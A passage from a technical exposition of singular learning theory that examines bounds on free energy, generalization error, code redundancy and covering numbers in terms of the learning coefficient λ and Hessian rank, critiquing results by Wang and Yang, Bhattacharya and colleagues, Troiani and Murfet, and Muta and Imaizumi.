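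A weak lower bound on F_n also holds at every n and d if the model contains q. The marginal likelihood divided by the true likelihood then averages 1 over datasets, so by Markov's inequality this ratio exceeds 100 in at most 1 percent of them. F_n is therefore more than 4.6 nats below n·L_n(w0) in at most 1 percent of datasets. This rules out the −253 nats in the table, but it doesn't establish a penalty close to λ log n.

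### From free energy to prediction error

The exact identity for the generalization error turns the volume bound into a statement about prediction. Adding the identity up over sample sizes gives

E[G_0] + E[G_1] + … + E[G_(n−1)] = E[F_n] − nS.

If the model contains q, then L(w0) = S, and the sum is at most nε − log V(ε). For the tanh network with a million hidden units that learns the zero function, the integral bound was at most 31 nats at a million data points. The prediction error, averaged over all sample sizes below a million, is therefore at most 0.000031 nats. This proves, without using λ or the expansion, that Bayesian prediction generalizes well in a network with two million weights.

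Wang and Yang bound the error at a particular sample size. Their result belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which bounds the average error of a distribution over models. They study a posterior with density proportional to exp(−ω·n·R_n(w))φ(w), where R_n is the average training loss and ω sets how strongly the data count. Let R be the excess population loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior average of R is at most

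(2/((1 − ωv/2)·ωn)) · [−log ∫ exp(−cnR(w)) φ(w) dw + log(2/δ)],

where c = ω(1 + ωv/2)/2. The number v comes from an assumption that the loss differences between a parameter and the best one have a variance at most proportional to their mean, with well-behaved tails. For squared error with predictions between −B and B and noise of variance σ² with Gaussian-like tails, v = 32B² + 4σ².

The number of parameters d doesn't appear in v, ω or c, so it can affect the bound only through the integral. With B = σ = 1 and ω = 1/36, the factor in front is 144/n. If the integral term is 31 nats, then at a million data points the mean squared error is at most 0.005 with 95 percent probability. But the theorem requires ω to be below 1/18 in this case, and the ordinary Bayesian posterior has ω = 1/2. The theorem therefore covers only posteriors that weight the data less than a ninth as strongly as the ordinary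 posterior does.

Wang and Yang then replace the integral term with λ log n − (m−1) log log n + C_0, where C_0 does not depend on n. They describe the resulting bounds as depending only on λ, but C_0 can grow with d, as it does in the amplifier model and in their bound for matrix completion. Their inequality with the integral is useful when d exceeds n, but the version with λ brings back the remainder problem.

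### When λ is enough for an upper bound

In one class of models, a small λ does guarantee a small penalty. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, study a single patch from Watanabe's change of coordinates, at first without the extra factor b in the prior. On the unit cube, K = w_1^(2k_1) ⋯ w_d^(2k_d) and the prior is proportional to w_1^(h_1) ⋯ w_d^(h_d).

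Their proof generalises the earlier calculation for a product of squared weights. The exponential variables that add up to −log K can now have different rates, (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and the m coordinates with the smallest rate, λ, determine how the volume shrinks. They conclude that

C_1·n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) < ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw < C_2·n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1).

Bhattacharya and colleagues call their results non-asymptotic, but they say only that C_1 and C_2 do not depend on n. For the product of 100 squared weights, the inequalities hold at every n ≥ 3 only if C_1 is at most about e^(−428) and C_2 is at least about e^(−9). The upper and lower bounds on the free energy are then at least 419 nats apart.

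An upper bound on the penalty is much easier, because we need only one coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate has the smallest rate. Every other factor of K is at most 1, so K ≤ w_1^(2k_1), which gives V(ε) ≥ ε^λ for every ε up to 1. Once n is well above λ, the penalty is therefore at most λ log n + 0.13 nats, whatever d is. The argument from small coefficients is thus correct for upper bounds in this class of models, where n only needs to be large compared with λ.

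Bhattacharya and colleagues prove a related bound for mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by treating the coordinates as independent. They show that the method's lower bound on the log of the integral is at least −λ log n − C, even though the coordinates are strongly dependent in the true posterior. They say only that C does not depend on n. The one-coordinate argument shows that C = 0.13 works here for every d once n is well above λ.

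The factor b reintroduces the dimension. In the amplifier model, the new coordinate u·exp(v_1 + … + v_(d−1)) turns K into a single square, but the change of coordinates multiplies the prior density by exp(−v_1 − … − v_(d−1)). This factor averages 0.632^(d−1), which is the constant c in that model's volume law. Bhattacharya and colleagues allow such a factor, but their constants then depend on it. For real data, they give an exact formula that includes sampling noise. The remainder after the leading term is small only if log n is large compared with a constant that depends on m and the noise stays bounded. They don't show that this noise bound is uniform in d.

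### Codes and programs

The same prior volume also appears when we analyze the length of a code for the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which includes the Pythia experiments discussed earlier, also contains a theorem about the redundancy of two-part codes. In a two-part code, the sender first names one distribution from a finite list and then encodes the data with it. The redundancy is the extra length compared with a code built from the true distribution.

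Every distribution in the model is within a divergence of ε = a/n of some entry in the list, where a is a constant. An entry's code length is minus the log of the fraction of parameter space within ε of that entry, so an entry that many parameter settings can approximate gets a short code. The redundancy is this code length plus the extra length from using a listed distribution instead of the true one. The argument up to this point does not require n to be large.

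*Compressibility Measures Complexity* then applies the volume law to get a redundancy of λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1). The theorem assumes that the model contains the true distribution, that there are finitely many outcomes, and that each outcome has probability at least p_min. The proof compares the volume around the true distribution with the volume around a listed one, which can lose about λ log(1/p_min) nats.

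If each outcome is one of 50,000 tokens, that loss is at least 10.8 nats per unit of λ. If each outcome is a full window of 2,048 tokens, as the paper suggests for language models, it is at least 22,000 nats per unit. This loss is proportional to λ and doesn't involve d directly, but the remainder also contains −log c, which can grow with d.

The paper's link to practical compression is less rigorous. Its approximate formula for description length gives (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight on an even grid. The derivation compares the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the low-loss region, as a stand-in for checking that the cell fits inside it. These conditions can differ a lot. If the low-loss region is a long, narrow valley in two dimensions, then λ = 1/2 and the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight at ε = 0.0001, but a square cell only fits across the valley with about 6.6 bits per weight.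 The volume argument underestimates the bits needed for simple rounding because an even grid can't exploit the flat direction.

Troiani and Murfet avoid this problem by considering all possible programs. The Solomonoff distribution M gives each string the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits, prints it. Because their sampling program is one of the programs that contribute to M,

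−log M(data) ≤ F_n + π²/6 + (program length in bits)·log 2.

The program has to include a description of the model, and this is where d enters. Part of the description is a number of at least √d times a constant that measures how sensitive the log-likelihood is to the weights. For a fixed sensitivity, the factor √d adds about 10 bits for a million weights. The prior and the range of the weights also need descriptions, which can be short if all the weights follow the same rule. Taking expectations and applying the volume bound gives

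E[−log M(data)] ≤ n·L(w0) + nε − log V(ε) + π²/6 + (program length in bits)·log 2.

This bound holds at every n and d for models that satisfy the computability conditions. It is only an upper bound, because other programs may describe the data more briefly.

### Hessian rank and covering numbers

Muta and Imaizumi study networks trained in the ordinary way rather than Bayesian averaging. They first prove the inequality mentioned earlier, that the Hessian at a local minimum w* has rank at most 2λ(w*). If the population loss is analytic, a change of coordinates near w* turns K into |u|² + g(v), where u has one coordinate for each direction of positive curvature, and g is nonnegative with no second-order terms. Since K is at least |u|², the region where K ≤ ε is no larger than the region where |u|² ≤ ε. So in any dimension, λ(w*) is at least half the number of coordinates in u.

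Their second theorem bounds a covering number, whose logarithm is the metric entropy that came up earlier. Here it counts the functions needed to come within τ of the loss function of every network within a distance δ of a global minimum w0. For every τ above Cδ², Muta and Imaizumi prove that this number is at most

(1 + 2A/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ(w0)).

The constant A limits how fast the loss on each example can change in the directions of positive curvature. In the other directions, each example's loss has zero gradient at w0, under assumptions that hold for log-likelihood losses when the model contains the truth. Moving in those directions within the ball therefore changes each loss by at most about Cδ². At resolutions coarser than that, only the coordinates u in the directions of positive curvature matter, so the proof only needs to cover a ball whose dimension is the rank of the Hessian.

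This proof gives a bound whose exponent is the rank of the Hessian. Muta and Imaizumi then use their first theorem to replace the rank with 2λ, which can only weaken the bound. At the origin of K = a²b², for example, the rank is 0 and a single function covers the whole ball, whereas 2λ is 1. The bound therefore supports Hessian rank as a measure of local complexity, and λ matters only because 2λ is an upper bound on the rank.

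From the covering bound they derive a bound on generalization. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), every network in the ball has

population loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λ(w0)AB/n) + C'δ² + η,

where B is the largest possible loss in the ball and C' is a multiple of C. If A = B = 1 and λ = 50, the square-root term is 9.6 at 10,000 data points, although the loss can't exceed 1. It falls below 1 only at about 920,000 data points. It also shrinks as √(λ/n), much more slowly than the λ/n of the Bayesian law.

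The number of parameters doesn't appear explicitly, but A, B, C and δ may depend on it, because Muta and Imaizumi prove only that suitable constants exist for each model. For instance, in the amplifier model with 1,000 amplifiers all set to 1/2, the curvature along u is 2e^1000. The proof requires δ times the curvature to be at most 1, so if the loss is the same on every example, δ can be at most e^(−1000)/2, even though the rank is 1 and λ is 1/2. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training ends in such a small ball.

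These results don't bound the free energy either. Covering numbers count the distinguishable functions in a ball, but the free energy also depends on the ball's prior probability. With a standard normal prior on 1,000 weights, a ball of radius 0.1 around zero has a probability of about e^(−5,260).

The experiments test the rank inequality in networks that are small enough to check. In a factorised linear model with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, the coefficients at three minima are 7, 10.5 and 7, and the Hessian ranks are 14, 21 and 12. The inequality is strict at the last minimum because higher-order terms add to λ but not to the rank. It also holds in a linear network with two hidden layers, where the paper's formula gives coefficients of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 and the ranks are 2, 3 and 5. (The text of the paper lists 0.5 in place of 1, but that would contradict the theorem.)

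Exact coefficients are not available for GELU networks, which use a smooth relative of the ReLU activation, so Muta and Imaizumi estimated them with the usual sampler, using 1,024 random inputs and a target of zero. Despite some fluctuations, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. The results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the inequality, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires an analytic loss. All of these networks had fewer than 150 parameters, so the experiments don't test the case where d exceeds n.

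The estimates also can't replace λ in the theorem. For a quadratic loss, an ideal sampler makes 2λ̂ equal to the sum of h/(h + γ/(nβ)) over the Hessian eigenvalues h. Muta and Imaizumi mention a sum of this form as MacKay's effective dimension and note that it is at most the rank. So 2λ̂ can be well below the rank, while 2λ is at least the rank. They suggest using 2λ to decide which small eigenvalues to ignore, but a cutoff based on 2λ̂ would depend on the temperature and the pull strength.

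### Can the Hessian show that λ is small?

The same change of coordinates also gives an upper bound on λ. The function g(v) has no second-order terms, and it can't have third-order terms either, because they would make it negative on one side of the minimum. It therefore grows no faster than a multiple of |v|⁴. If the Hessian has rank r, the region where K ≤ ε includes points with |u| up to about ε^(1/2) and |v| up to about ε^(1/4). Its volume is at least a constant times ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4), so

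r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The upper bound is always at least d/4. For a network with a million weights and a Hessian of rank 100, λ could be anywhere from 50 to 250,025. With n = 10,000 data points, that range runs from far below n to about 25 times n.

The range is this wide because the Hessian is zero both in directions where the loss rises as the fourth power and in directions where it doesn't rise at all. In the tanh network with 128 hidden units, the Hessian is zero when all the weights are zero, so the upper bound there is 256/4 = 64, but the exact coefficient is 5.65. To prove that λ is that small, Watanabe and Aoyagi had to work out how the higher-order terms of the loss interact.
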